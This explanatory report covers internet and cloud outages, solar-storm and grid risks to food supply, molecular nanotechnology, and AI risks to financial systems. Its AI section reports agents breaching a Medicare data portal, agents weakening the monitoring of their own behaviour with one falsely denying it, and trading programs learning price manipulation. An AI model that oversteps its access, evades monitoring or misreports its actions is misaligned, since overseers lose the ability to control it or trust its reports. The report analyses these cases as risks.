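Amazon Web Services (AWS) is one of the largest cloud providers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how a small error in the naming system disrupted AWS for more than 14 hours. Two copies of a program were updating the address of a database in northern Virginia. The slower copy replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted the old list as out of date. Other systems could then no longer find the database, although it still worked.

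The trouble then spread as follows, in Pacific time:

1. At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, the address disappeared. Systems that needed a new connection to the database began to fail.
2. By 2:25 a.m., engineers had restored the address. But the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it tried to reconnect them all. Attempts expired before it could finish, then joined the queue again.
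3. At 5:28 a.m., after engineers had limited new requests and restarted parts of the system, customers could start some new virtual servers again. A backlog left many of these without a working network connection.
4. Automatic checks treated some of the unconnected servers as faulty and removed working capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.
5. By 2:20 p.m., most services had recovered.

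Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but dealing with the consequences took almost 12 more. AWS had no established procedure for this, so the engineers worked carefully to avoid making things worse. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, so customers who didn't need new ones suffered less harm.

Users of Slack and Snapchat noticed the disruption, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* cites an estimate that the outage might cost $581 million.

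### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many users lost access to Microsoft's email and other office services for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). The disruption reached 74 countries.

Microsoft (2026) attributed the outage to a hidden defect in the servers that connect users to their email. The defect caused a failure only when three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. When servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed their traffic. Rerouting usually protects a network, but it can overload the equipment that still works.

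Anderson Economic Group put the damage from the global Microsoft outage at more than $7 billion, a figure that Life.ru's *Ущерб от глобального сбоя Microsoft оценили более чем в $7 млрд* (2026) took from the German newspaper Bild. This is seven times the firm's early estimate for the CrowdStrike outage but about half of Parametrix's, so the available figures don't show which outage cost more.

A loss of $7 billion is about 2% of one day's world output. In Southern Illinois University's *SIU experts* (2026), the economist Kevin Sylwester doubts that the outage will be visible in economic data six months later, because businesses can make up delayed work. This is reasonable for a one-day failure, but serious local harm may not show up in national output. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that chlorine injured 15 guests at a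 German theme park hotel after the outage blocked alerts.

### How analysts estimate the cost

Some countries shut down the internet deliberately, for example during protests or elections. A simple estimate of the cost, which also works for accidental outages, is:

cost = hours × output per hour × share that depends on the internet × share of that output lost

Suppose a country produces $100 million of output an hour, 10% of which depends on the internet. If a 24-hour shutdown stops half of that activity, it costs 24 × $100 million × 10% × 50%, or $120 million. The length of the shutdown and the hourly output are easy to find, but the two percentages often require guesswork, and doubling either one doubles the estimate.

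Some estimates of outage costs come from surveys of companies. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites a report from the software company Splunk that puts the cost at $15,000 a minute and $300 million a year for an average large company. Together, these figures imply 20,000 minutes, or almost 14 days, of downtime a year, which seems high unless the companies counted many partial failures or several systems at once. Haranas cites another supplier, New Relic, which estimates about $31,000 a minute for high-impact outages. Both suppliers sell tools for detecting such problems, and neither average would apply to a small shop.

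Insurers count only part of the loss, because a policy may exclude accidental failures at an outside provider or pay only after a waiting period. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, reports that the severe part of the November outage lasted about 18 hours, longer than the usual waiting period of 8 to 12 hours. The risk analysis company CyberCube still expected insured losses below $100 million, partly because workarounds were widely available. The highest estimate Howard collected is about a tenth of the $7 billion total.

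Researchers can also compare simulations with and without an outage. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* describes a blackout model that used a survey to set the severity and duration of production stoppages. The model estimated a possible loss of 2.7 trillion yen after allowing for recovery and substitution. This estimate depends on whether managers can judge how they would cope.

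### Why longer outages cost more per day

Short outages often cause little economic loss because businesses can catch up. A factory that normally runs at 90% of capacity can make up one lost day by working at full capacity for nine days. After a two-week stoppage, it would need 18 weeks at full capacity to catch up, and some customers would probably have bought elsewhere by then. A restaurant could never make up most of its lost sales.

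Longer outages also exhaust the stocks and credit that keep a business going. A hypothetical food distributor that loses its ordering system might lose 5% of its output on the first day, when it can work from printed orders. It might lose 20% a day on days two and three, when staff must phone each customer, and 50% a day for the rest of the week as stocks run out in the wrong places. In the second week, it might lose 80% a day as suppliers refuse further credit.

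| Length of outage | Total loss, in days of normal output | First day's loss × number of days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 days | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 7 days | 2.45 | 0.35 |
| 14 days | 8.05 | 0.70 |

In this invented example, a two-week outage costs 161 times as much as a one-day outage, so multiplying the first day's loss by 14 would underestimate the total by more than 90%.

When an internet failure stops card payments, shops can still take cash, but customers will soon need more from cash machines, which may rely on the same connection. Estimates based on outages that lasted hours are therefore weak evidence about the effects of an outage that lasts weeks.

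### Decentralised networks and concentrated services

The internet is unlikely to fail completely because it has no central switch. If one link breaks, networks can usually send data by another route. They belong to thousands of organisations and use different equipment, so one accident should not disable all of them.

Recent failures support this argument. The Google power failure affected one of three London zones, and Amazon's database lost its address in one region. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but customers could move their work to centres elsewhere.

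However, rerouting cannot help if the service at the other end has stopped. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Hit by Global Outage Days After ACCC Crackdown* quotes Saqib Kakvi, an academic at Royal Holloway in London, who says cloud services have become concentrated in Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A business can have two internet connections and still depend on one of these companies for its records, email and payments. Losing that company is like losing a hub in a network model, except that this hub also provides the service itself.

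After the 2025 outage, AWS turned off the faulty address program worldwide, which suggests that its other regions had the same weakness. Some customers outside Virginia also lost access to data because software in their own region had to contact a system in Virginia. The error required unlucky timing, so it was unlikely to cause every region to fail at once, but the distance between regions alone would not have prevented this.

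More varied equipment would remove some shared flaws but make systems harder to run. In November 2026, American aviation authorities stopped flights after a network failure. Haranas reports that L3Harris, a technology contractor, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

The argument from decentralised design is convincing for the movement of data, but much less so for the services people use. A worldwide loss of one important service for several days is plausible, given what happened in 2024 and 2026. A permanent loss is much harder to explain, because software faults usually leave the equipment intact and governments and companies would have strong reasons to prioritise repairs. However, engineers may need the failed systems to carry out the repairs. Amazon's staff had to restore some of their own internal tools before recovery could continue.

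### Solar storms and submarine cables

A solar storm could cause a longer failure by damaging equipment in many countries at once. The Sun sometimes ejects a cloud of charged material that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field can drive electric currents through long conductors. The largest recorded storm, the Carrington event of 1859, severely damaged the telegraph network.

In 2021, the computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi argued that a severe solar storm could split the internet into disconnected parts. Such a storm can induce electric currents in the copper conductor of a long submarine cable. This conductor powers repeaters, which boost the light signal in the cable's optical fibres. Repeaters normally run on a steady current of about 1 ampere, and a large surge could burn them out, although the fibres themselves would not be directly affected. Jyothi considered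 long cables at high latitudes, such as those between North America and Europe, especially vulnerable. A new cable takes two to three years to build, so losing many at once could isolate some regions for a long time.

Google engineers tested part of this argument with measurements from real cables. Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues (2022), in *Solar storms and submarine internet cables*, compared a month of voltage records from four ocean cables with magnetic readings near their ends. They found that:

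V = 0.44 × J^0.97

V is the average increase in voltage at the two ends, and J measures rapid changes in the magnetic field. The exponent is close to 1, so doubling J roughly doubles V.

A severe storm in 1989 raised the voltage on an Atlantic cable by about 300 volts. Castellanos and colleagues assumed that the Carrington event was two to three times as strong, and estimated that a storm of that strength would raise the voltage by just under 1,000 volts. In their example, the power supply at each end of an Atlantic cable normally provides 5,226 volts and can provide 12,000, which leaves 6,774 volts at each end to compensate for a storm. If one supply had already failed, the other would have only about 1,500 volts to spare.

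They also disagree with Jyothi about the effect of cable length. They found no clear connection between a cable's length and the voltage change, which they explained by noting that seawater shields the deeper sections and most of the voltage arises near the coasts. A cable across the Pacific therefore need not be at greater risk than a shorter one. They concluded that cables would survive even a storm ten times as strong as the Carrington event, although power supplies might shut down safely and need a manual restart.

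This is strong evidence against widespread destruction of submarine cables, but it involves a large extrapolation, because the storms in the new data raised voltages by only about 10 volts. The 1989 measurement fitted the pattern and covers part of the extrapolated range, but it came from one cable. Google also has a commercial interest in the safety of cables, although cable operators are among the few who have the necessary data.

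### Solar storms and power grids

Castellanos and colleagues think the main danger to the internet is damage to power grids on land. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023) examines what would happen if a storm disabled the twenty connected grids that extend beyond 40° latitude, north or south. Earlier work, which considered only the location of equipment, estimated that about 40% of most types of internet infrastructure was at risk. The share is much larger when whole grids fail, because those grids also power places closer to the equator, such as most of California.

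That result describes a worst case, since it assumes a whole grid fails if any part of it is in the danger zone. *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (2026) gives a far smaller figure for the United States. A storm with a 250-year return period would affect substations that serve 5.8 million people, less than 2% of the population. But counting people by substation can miss those who lose power because the wider grid shuts down.

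The geomagnetic storm of 1989 knocked out Quebec's grid, and about 6 million people lost power. Most had it back after roughly nine hours because most of the equipment survived. A storm would have to destroy many large transformers to cause a blackout lasting months. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) reports that replacements take 12 to 24 months to make, partly because manufacturers customise them.

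### From lost power to lost food

If the internet failed but the power stayed on, factories could still make fertiliser and companies could arrange deliveries by other means, although with serious delays. A worldwide loss of electricity would remove many of these options.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) lists catastrophic infrastructure loss among four types of disaster that could reduce the world's calorie production by at least 5%. Moersdorf and colleagues, some of whom work at ALLFED, considered four possible causes of such a loss: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work. They assumed that the power grid had failed worldwide and calculated the effect on crops, but did not estimate the probability of any of the causes.

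Losing electricity affects harvests mainly by cutting off the supplies farmers buy. Without power, most industry stops, including the production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Farmers can ration existing stocks for a time, but eventually they have to manage without tractors, powered irrigation and industrial fertiliser.

The researchers divided the world's farmland into small areas and used a statistical model to relate current yields to fertiliser and manure, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate. They then changed the inputs to represent the disaster. For maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, they found:

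- **In the first year**, with rationed stocks, yields fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop.
- **After stocks run out**, yields fall by 35–48%.

Some parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farms use fewer industrial inputs. The four crops provide 57% of the calories in the human diet, so losing 35–48% of them would cut total calories by about 20–27% if all other food production stayed the same.

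The model probably understates some losses. Moersdorf and colleagues left out improved crop varieties because they lacked suitable data. They also compared areas that farm in different ways today, which is a poor substitute for observing a sudden change. A farmer whose tractor has just run out of fuel probably lacks the oxen and the skill to use them that a farmer who already works without a tractor may have.

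Lower yields also do not lead directly to deaths. If people eat 60 of every 100 tonnes of grain and farm animals eat the other 40, people could still eat as much grain as before after a 40% fall in the harvest, although they would have far less meat and milk. Governments would have to divert animal feed quickly and transport it to the people who need it. Without fuel and power for deliveries, a city could run out of food long before the first poor harvest.

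## Nanotechnology

The kind of nanotechnology listed as a catastrophic risk does not exist yet, unlike malware attacks and internet outages, which happen every year. Many products already on sale are also called nanotechnology.

### Nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing

Most of today's nanotechnology consists of nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes and the fine mineral particles in some sunscreens. Their main hazard is toxicity. A worker might inhale fibres that damage the lungs, or particles might wash into a river. The harm usually stays close to the factory or the product, and nanomaterials cannot copy themselves. A widely used toxic material could still hurt people in many countries, as asbestos did, but the harm would occur over decades, giving regulators time to ban the material.

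The catastrophic scenarios depend on molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, which *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* compares to a very fast 3D printer. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy excludes nanomaterials from this category because they don't allow programmable manufacturing of objects large enough to see.

In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin (2022) set thresholds for a version of nanotechnology that would matter to the world. It would make a wide range of complex, high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, and each kilogram of machinery would produce a kilogram of goods within three days.

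### What researchers had built by 2026

Ribosomes in living cells build proteins by joining amino acids in a specified order, so the simplest form of molecular manufacturing is clearly possible. Snodin points out that no similar example in nature proves the feasibility of the fast, stiff machines that would make cheap goods in bulk.

The chemist Nadrian Seeman and his colleagues built a cube and other shapes from DNA, as well as a two-legged strand that "walks" along larger molecules, according to *Molecular Manufacturing*, an article from Dartmouth College. Other groups fold DNA into chosen shapes, a technique called DNA origami. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) discusses the use of DNA origami in medicine and biosensing. In 2013 chemists announced an artificial molecular machine that assembled peptides, short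 chains of amino acids.

Proteins offer another route. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that designed proteins could form machinery for positioning other molecules. Protein design remained difficult for 40 years, until AI systems could predict protein structures and design new proteins. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that this removes the main obstacle. However, a protein that folds as intended is only a component, and Snodin noted in 2022 that nobody had yet used protein structures to position molecules for assembly.

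The result closest to Drexler's original idea came from a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon in four steps, at 4 degrees above absolute zero:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the coated silicon surface, which left two reactive spots.
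2. They took a "tool" molecule that carried a carbon pair and removed the iodine atom protecting it.
3. They brought the pair and the spots together in steps of 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre), taking an image after each, until a bond formed.
4. They pulled the tool away. Its own link to the carbon broke, and the pair stayed on the silicon.

The first transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. A structure of eight carbon atoms needed four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the chance of completing it without an error was about 70%. The largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms.

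This partly answers an old objection from critics such as the chemist Richard Smalley, who argued that a tool would stick to the atom it was meant to place. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) explains that the carbon pair starts as part of the tool, so nothing has to pick it up, and the right bond breaks as the tool withdraws.

Other reactions need different tools. When Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, it deposited carbon only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced one of the tool's germanium atoms with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials, and they used it to make structures by removing about ten atoms one after another.

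These experiments are still very far from a factory. By one estimate, the simplest self-copying machine would contain 70 million atoms, about four million times as many as the largest carbon pattern. At a 93% success rate, the chance of 100 correct transfers in a row is about 1 in 1,400. Even with one error per million steps, a machine that took 35 million steps to build would contain about 35 errors. The experiments are also much slower than Drexler's designs, in which an arm performs a million operations per second. Cowie and colleagues stopped to take an image after every approach and used a fresh tool for every pair.

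### Self-replicators and their limits

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast such machines could consume the living world. The estimate of 70 million atoms is his. He thought a machine of that size could copy itself in about 100 seconds, while the fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes. Without other limits, the total mass of the machines would grow as:

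M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

The first self-copying machine would have a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. The machines would run out of carbon at a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, which they would reach after 76 copying times, or just over two hours.

Physical constraints would slow the spread of self-replicating machines. Wind would take nearly a month to carry them around the world from one release site, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. Some designs contain up to 8% sulphur, while living matter contains about 0.2%, so the shortage of sulphur could slow copying by a factor of about 40. A designer might avoid this problem by using other elements.

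Waste heat would make it hard for self-replicating machines to consume the biosphere quickly without warming the planet. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machines would release 100 megajoules, so converting the biosphere's 5 × 10¹⁵ kg would release 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth 4°C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ more watts into space and would need 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, to shed this heat. Faster conversion would warm the planet by more than 4°C.

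| Average surface temperature | Minimum time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C above the model's starting point) | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 7 weeks |
| 100°C | 12 days |

These figures are rough because the model leaves out the greenhouse effect, and they limit how fast replicators could work undetected more than how fast they could cause destruction. Replicators that heated the surface to boiling point could still consume the biosphere within weeks, but everyone would notice. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond. This makes the large assumption that defenders would have molecular technology as advanced as the replicators. He also considered an accident highly unlikely, because designing a machine that could digest all kinds of living matter would take long, deliberate effort.

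In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argue that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler describes systems that don't copy themselves as simpler and more efficient. A molecular factory could depend on an outside supply of purified chemicals, electricity and instructions. It might make parts for another factory, but it could not run in the wild. This is a good reason not to expect grey goo as an industrial accident, but it would not stop someone from building replicators as a weapon.

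Factories could still multiply quickly under human control. If machinery that met Snodin's threshold could make more of itself, one kilogram would become a million tonnes after 30 doublings, or 90 days, provided its owners could supply enough energy and materials.

### Economic effects of very cheap manufacturing

A molecular factory producing goods at Snodin's price threshold of $1,000 per kilogram would undercut only some products. It could undercut a 200-gram phone that costs $1,000, or $5,000 per kilogram, but not a new car, at roughly $20 to $30 per kilogram, or steel, at about $1. Energy also limits how far the factory's costs could fall. If production used 100 megajoules per kilogram, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy alone would cost $2.80 per kilogram, more than the price of steel, so steelworks might survive even if chip factories did not.

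*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) notes that industry made up 30% of world GDP, a declining share, so the direct economic effect of nanotechnology might be fairly small. Manufacturing alone is closer to 15%, because "industry" normally includes construction, mining and utilities. Halving the cost of all manufactured goods would therefore save buyers about 7.5% of GDP. That is a gain, so any catastrophe would have to come from the speed of the change, the losses of particular groups or the ways people used the technology.

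**Factories and mines could lose their value.** Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013) predicts that molecular manufacturing will reduce demand for labour, raw materials and capital. Suppose a bank has lent $80 million against a $100 million factory. If competition from molecular manufacturing cuts the factory's value to $30 million and its owner goes bankrupt, the bank loses at least $50 million. Many such losses in one year could cause a banking crisis, but if the change took 30 years, most owners could repay their loans first.

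If nanotechnology let every country make its own goods, trade could shrink. Exporters would lose income, and governments would have less reason to keep the peace with their suppliers. Pamlin and Armstrong considered a breakdown of trade one of the greatest threats from nanotechnology. But countries would still need to trade food, fuel and raw materials, and scholars disagree about how much trade prevents war.

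**A few owners could control the machines.** A company or state with a monopoly could keep prices high and take most of the gains. Pamlin and Armstrong expected firms with large investments to gain influence over their regulators. But making the machines available to everyone would also be dangerous, because terrorists could use them.

**Weapons could become cheap.** Pamlin and Armstrong worried about arsenals that could include drones, cruise missiles and, if nanotechnology made it easy to enrich uranium, nuclear bombs. They feared an arms race less stable than the nuclear stalemate, because the weapons would keep changing. They also thought cheap surveillance might catch people who were rearming. Snodin adds that states might replace nuclear weapons with ones that are more useful and less likely to end civilisation.

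The chapter's evidence is dated. It treats the first 3D-printed gun, from May 2013, as a sign that people would very probably use nanotechnology to make weapons. Since then, ordinary factories have made armed drones cheap and plentiful, so part of the feared change has happened without molecular manufacturing.

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Machines place atoms quickly and almost without error | unproven engineering |
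| They make complex goods in bulk at low cost | unproven engineering |
| Competing factories lose value | standard economic reasoning |
| Bad loans cause a banking crisis | economic reasoning, if the change is sudden |
| Trade collapses and wars become more likely | disputed economics and politics |
| Small groups build nuclear weapons | unproven engineering and weak policing |

The best-supported steps lead to an economic crisis, which would be far less severe than a global catastrophe. Mass deaths would require the last two steps. Pamlin and Armstrong thought extinction was likely only if civilisation collapsed and the survivors could not rebuild.

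### Why nanotechnology has become less prominent

Drexler predicted in 1986 that molecular assemblers would arrive within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*. They did not, and other technologies seemed more urgent. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers the risks potentially significant but less pressing because few people are investing in the technology.

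The word "nanotechnology" also now often refers to largely unrelated materials science, according to notes of a conversation with Drexler published by Open Philanthropy (2015). Drexler complains that nanomaterials researchers "hijacked" the word to attract funding. The argument about grey goo made the subject look like science fiction and, in Drexler's view, drew attention away from competition between states.

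Lists of risks based on past disasters tend to leave out molecular manufacturing. Of the reasons for leaving it out, only slow progress and low investment are evidence that the risk is small, and both could change.

### When molecular manufacturing could arrive

Snodin, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gave one of the few explicit assessments. He estimated a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 5–25% chance that molecular manufacturing, a somewhat narrower category, is possible. His median arrival date for advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is possible, was 2110. He guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years.

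His estimate for 2040 depends heavily on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He saw a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without such AI coming first. For the case in which AI does come first, he multiplied three guesses:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (AI develops it in time) ≈ 3%

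The total is 4–5%. Snodin called these numbers "very made up" and invited readers to substitute their own. Raising only the first guess to 50% would increase the product from 3% to 10%.

He expected development to take a long time and to give clear warning signs. He also thought that if the engineering proved surprisingly easy, it would most likely be through work with scanning probe microscopes, which is CBN's approach. The company's 2026 results are therefore a modest reason to raise his estimate, although most of the engineering remains to be done.

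Some AI researchers expect much faster progress. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could quickly become far better than human experts, but objects that almost nobody has worked out how hard molecular nanotechnology would be to build. It proposes choosing a specific design, stating what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and estimating the time and resources they would need to build it.

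Drexler is more cautious than Cotra. He thinks AI will determine how fast nanotechnology advances because design is the bottleneck, but he still expects a long development process, with several more generations of materials and devices after protein engineering.

How much AI could speed up development depends on how much of the work is design. If design takes 90% of the time and AI makes it 100 times faster, a 50-year project would take about five and a half years. If half the time is spent on experiments that AI cannot speed up, the project would still take more than 25 years. CBN's work has so far required a lot of experimentation, since chemists had to synthesise each new tool and test it on real silicon.

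## Artificial intelligence

AI is already part of everyday business, so some of its risks are easier to study than those of molecular manufacturing. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 British financial firms in 2026, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The best-documented risks, which concern financial markets, shared suppliers, automated work, jobs and investment, could cause a recession or a banking crisis. Losing control of very capable AI systems could be far worse, but the evidence for that risk is much less direct.

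### Trading programs that act alike

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators in the major economies. FSB (2024) identified four weaknesses that AI could aggravate: dependence on outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and errors in the models that firms rely on.

Markets could move together if many funds train similar models on similar data, because the models may then all recommend selling at once. The sales lower prices, which can prompt the models to recommend more sales. Suppose each fall in price leads to enough selling to cause a further fall k times as large. An initial fall of 1% then grows to:

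total fall = 1% × (1 + k + k² + …) = 1% ÷ (1 − k)

The price falls by 2% if k is 0.5 and by 10% if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until somebody intervenes. Investors who buy when prices drop reduce k. For example, sellers might add 0.8 to k while these buyers subtract 0.3, which leaves 0.5. If the buyers adopted the same models as the sellers, k could rise above 1 and nobody would be left to stop the fall.

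A flash crash is a sudden collapse in prices that largely reverses within minutes, as happened to American shares in May 2010. In an IMF post, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) warns that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information. He adds that the models are hard to interpret, so authorities may struggle to explain what is happening during a crisis.

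Some evidence suggests that AI-run funds trade more in a panic. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) cites an IMF finding that exchange-traded funds run with AI bought and sold more than other funds, and that their trading spiked in March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets. This doesn't show that the funds all traded in the same direction or that they moved prices. Price manipulation is another danger. In a Wharton School simulation, trading programs that never communicated gradually learned to do it by responding to each other's trades, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

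The main reason to doubt that AI will soon cause a crash is that few firms let it decide what to trade. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not. In the British survey, at most 9% of firms expected to use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) within a year for sensitive work such as trading or making payments. Computers handle about 70% of American share trading, according to Rodríguez Fernández, but many of the programs they run follow simple rules, such as splitting a large order into small ones.

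Adrian also expects benefits in normal conditions, when AI can lower trading costs and help prices reflect news faster. It could make investors' decisions more varied, provided firms don't all use the same models. Exchanges can halt trading, so a flash crash does lasting damage mainly if it causes bankruptcies or days of panic selling.

Rodríguez Fernández thinks AI could also make bank runs even faster than the one on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. If software moved customers' savings at the first sign of trouble, a central bank would have less time to arrange a loan. But the 2023 run did not require AI, and deposit insurance would still protect most small savers.

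### Dependence on a few suppliers

A failure at a shared AI supplier could disrupt many banks even if their own staff and software did nothing wrong. This would be a common-mode failure, like one caused by a faulty security update. Adrian considers reliance on shared suppliers the main systemic risk from AI in financial infrastructure.

The regulators' surveys suggest that British firms are becoming more dependent on outside suppliers. The 2026 figures below come from DIGIT and from Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Some of the 2024 figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

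| British financial firms | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Outside suppliers' share of the most important AI systems | 35% | 53% |
| Top three suppliers' share of cloud relationships | 73% | 79% (includes computing power) |

Different firms answered each year, and the last row covers slightly different services, so the changes are only approximate. Firms also know little about the AI systems they buy. Wraight reports that 24% of firms had deep knowledge of their suppliers' systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

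The harm from a failure also depends on how critical each service is and how easily firms could replace it, which FSB (2025) considered alongside concentration in a follow-up report on monitoring AI. A bank can manage for a week without AI that summarises meetings, but if it loses the AI it uses to detect fraud, it may have to block payments or accept more theft.

Replacing a model may be easier than replacing a cloud provider. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found in an international survey that 76% of industry respondents used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. These shares total 168%, so many firms must use models from more than one developer. However, a second model is a poor backup if it runs in the same data centre as the first. In the same survey, the top three cloud providers served more than 80% of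 the industry.

Large suppliers may still fail less often than a small bank's own systems would. Britain has responded to the concentration of suppliers by moving to supervise them directly. The Treasury designated the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical, and regulators were due to begin oversight in July 2026. Specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Adrian warns that regulators can also make concentration worse, for example by implicitly favouring a few approved suppliers.

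### Agents that act wrongly

A chatbot's mistake usually does no harm until a person acts on it, but an AI agent can send a payment, delete a file or cancel an order itself. If many companies use the same agent, the same mistake may affect all of them on the same day.

Suppose 5,000 companies use the same AI agent to pay their suppliers, and an update causes it to reject valid invoices. If each company receives 200 invoices a day, a million go unpaid daily. After three days, some of the unpaid suppliers might be unable to pay their own staff. A clerk who misunderstood the rules would affect only one company, and a colleague would probably notice the mistake.

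By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one of these agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

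In October, OpenAI described two cases that are more worrying for anyone who relies on supervision. The agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behaviour, and one of them then falsely denied it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

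These incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions outside a laboratory, but how often this happens is unknown because nobody has published the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treats the incidents as a sign of how hard it is to control single agents and groups of interacting agents. It concludes that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

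Most firms still limit the autonomy of their agents. In the British survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Another 22% used agents that needed human approval for some actions, and 46% used agents that could act within fixed rules. An error in a system that only advises people is usually easy to correct, and even a wrong payment can often be reversed.

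Human approval is a weaker protection if the approver must check hundreds of requests and almost all of them are fine. Supervision after deployment also looks weak. DIGIT reports that 94% of these firms had company-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. I think a costly failure across many companies is plausible within a few years, though most would probably switch the agent off and return to manual work within days. The harm would be greater at companies that no longer employed anyone who could do that work.

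### Rapid loss of jobs

AI could also disrupt an economy by working so well that companies replace many employees within a short time. Those workers would lose income and spend less, and the businesses where they shop could then cut jobs as well.

The size of this effect depends on who gains from the savings. Suppose wages make up 60% of GDP and AI replaces 5% of the wage bill in a single year:

1. Workers lose pay equal to 3% of GDP.
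2. The government borrows to pay unemployment benefits that replace 40% of this, so the remaining loss is 1.8%.
3. The workers cut their spending by 90% of the remaining loss, or 1.62% of GDP.
4. Companies save 3% of GDP in wages. If their owners spend or invest 30% of the saving that year, demand rises by 0.9%.

Demand would fall by 0.72% of GDP before any further job losses. Spread over ten years, the same displacement would reduce demand by only about 0.07% of GDP a year, which a central bank could easily offset with lower interest rates. Demand would also fall less if companies passed on savings as lower prices. But if AI replaced 20% of the wage bill in one year, the initial fall would be almost 3% of GDP, about the size of a serious recession.

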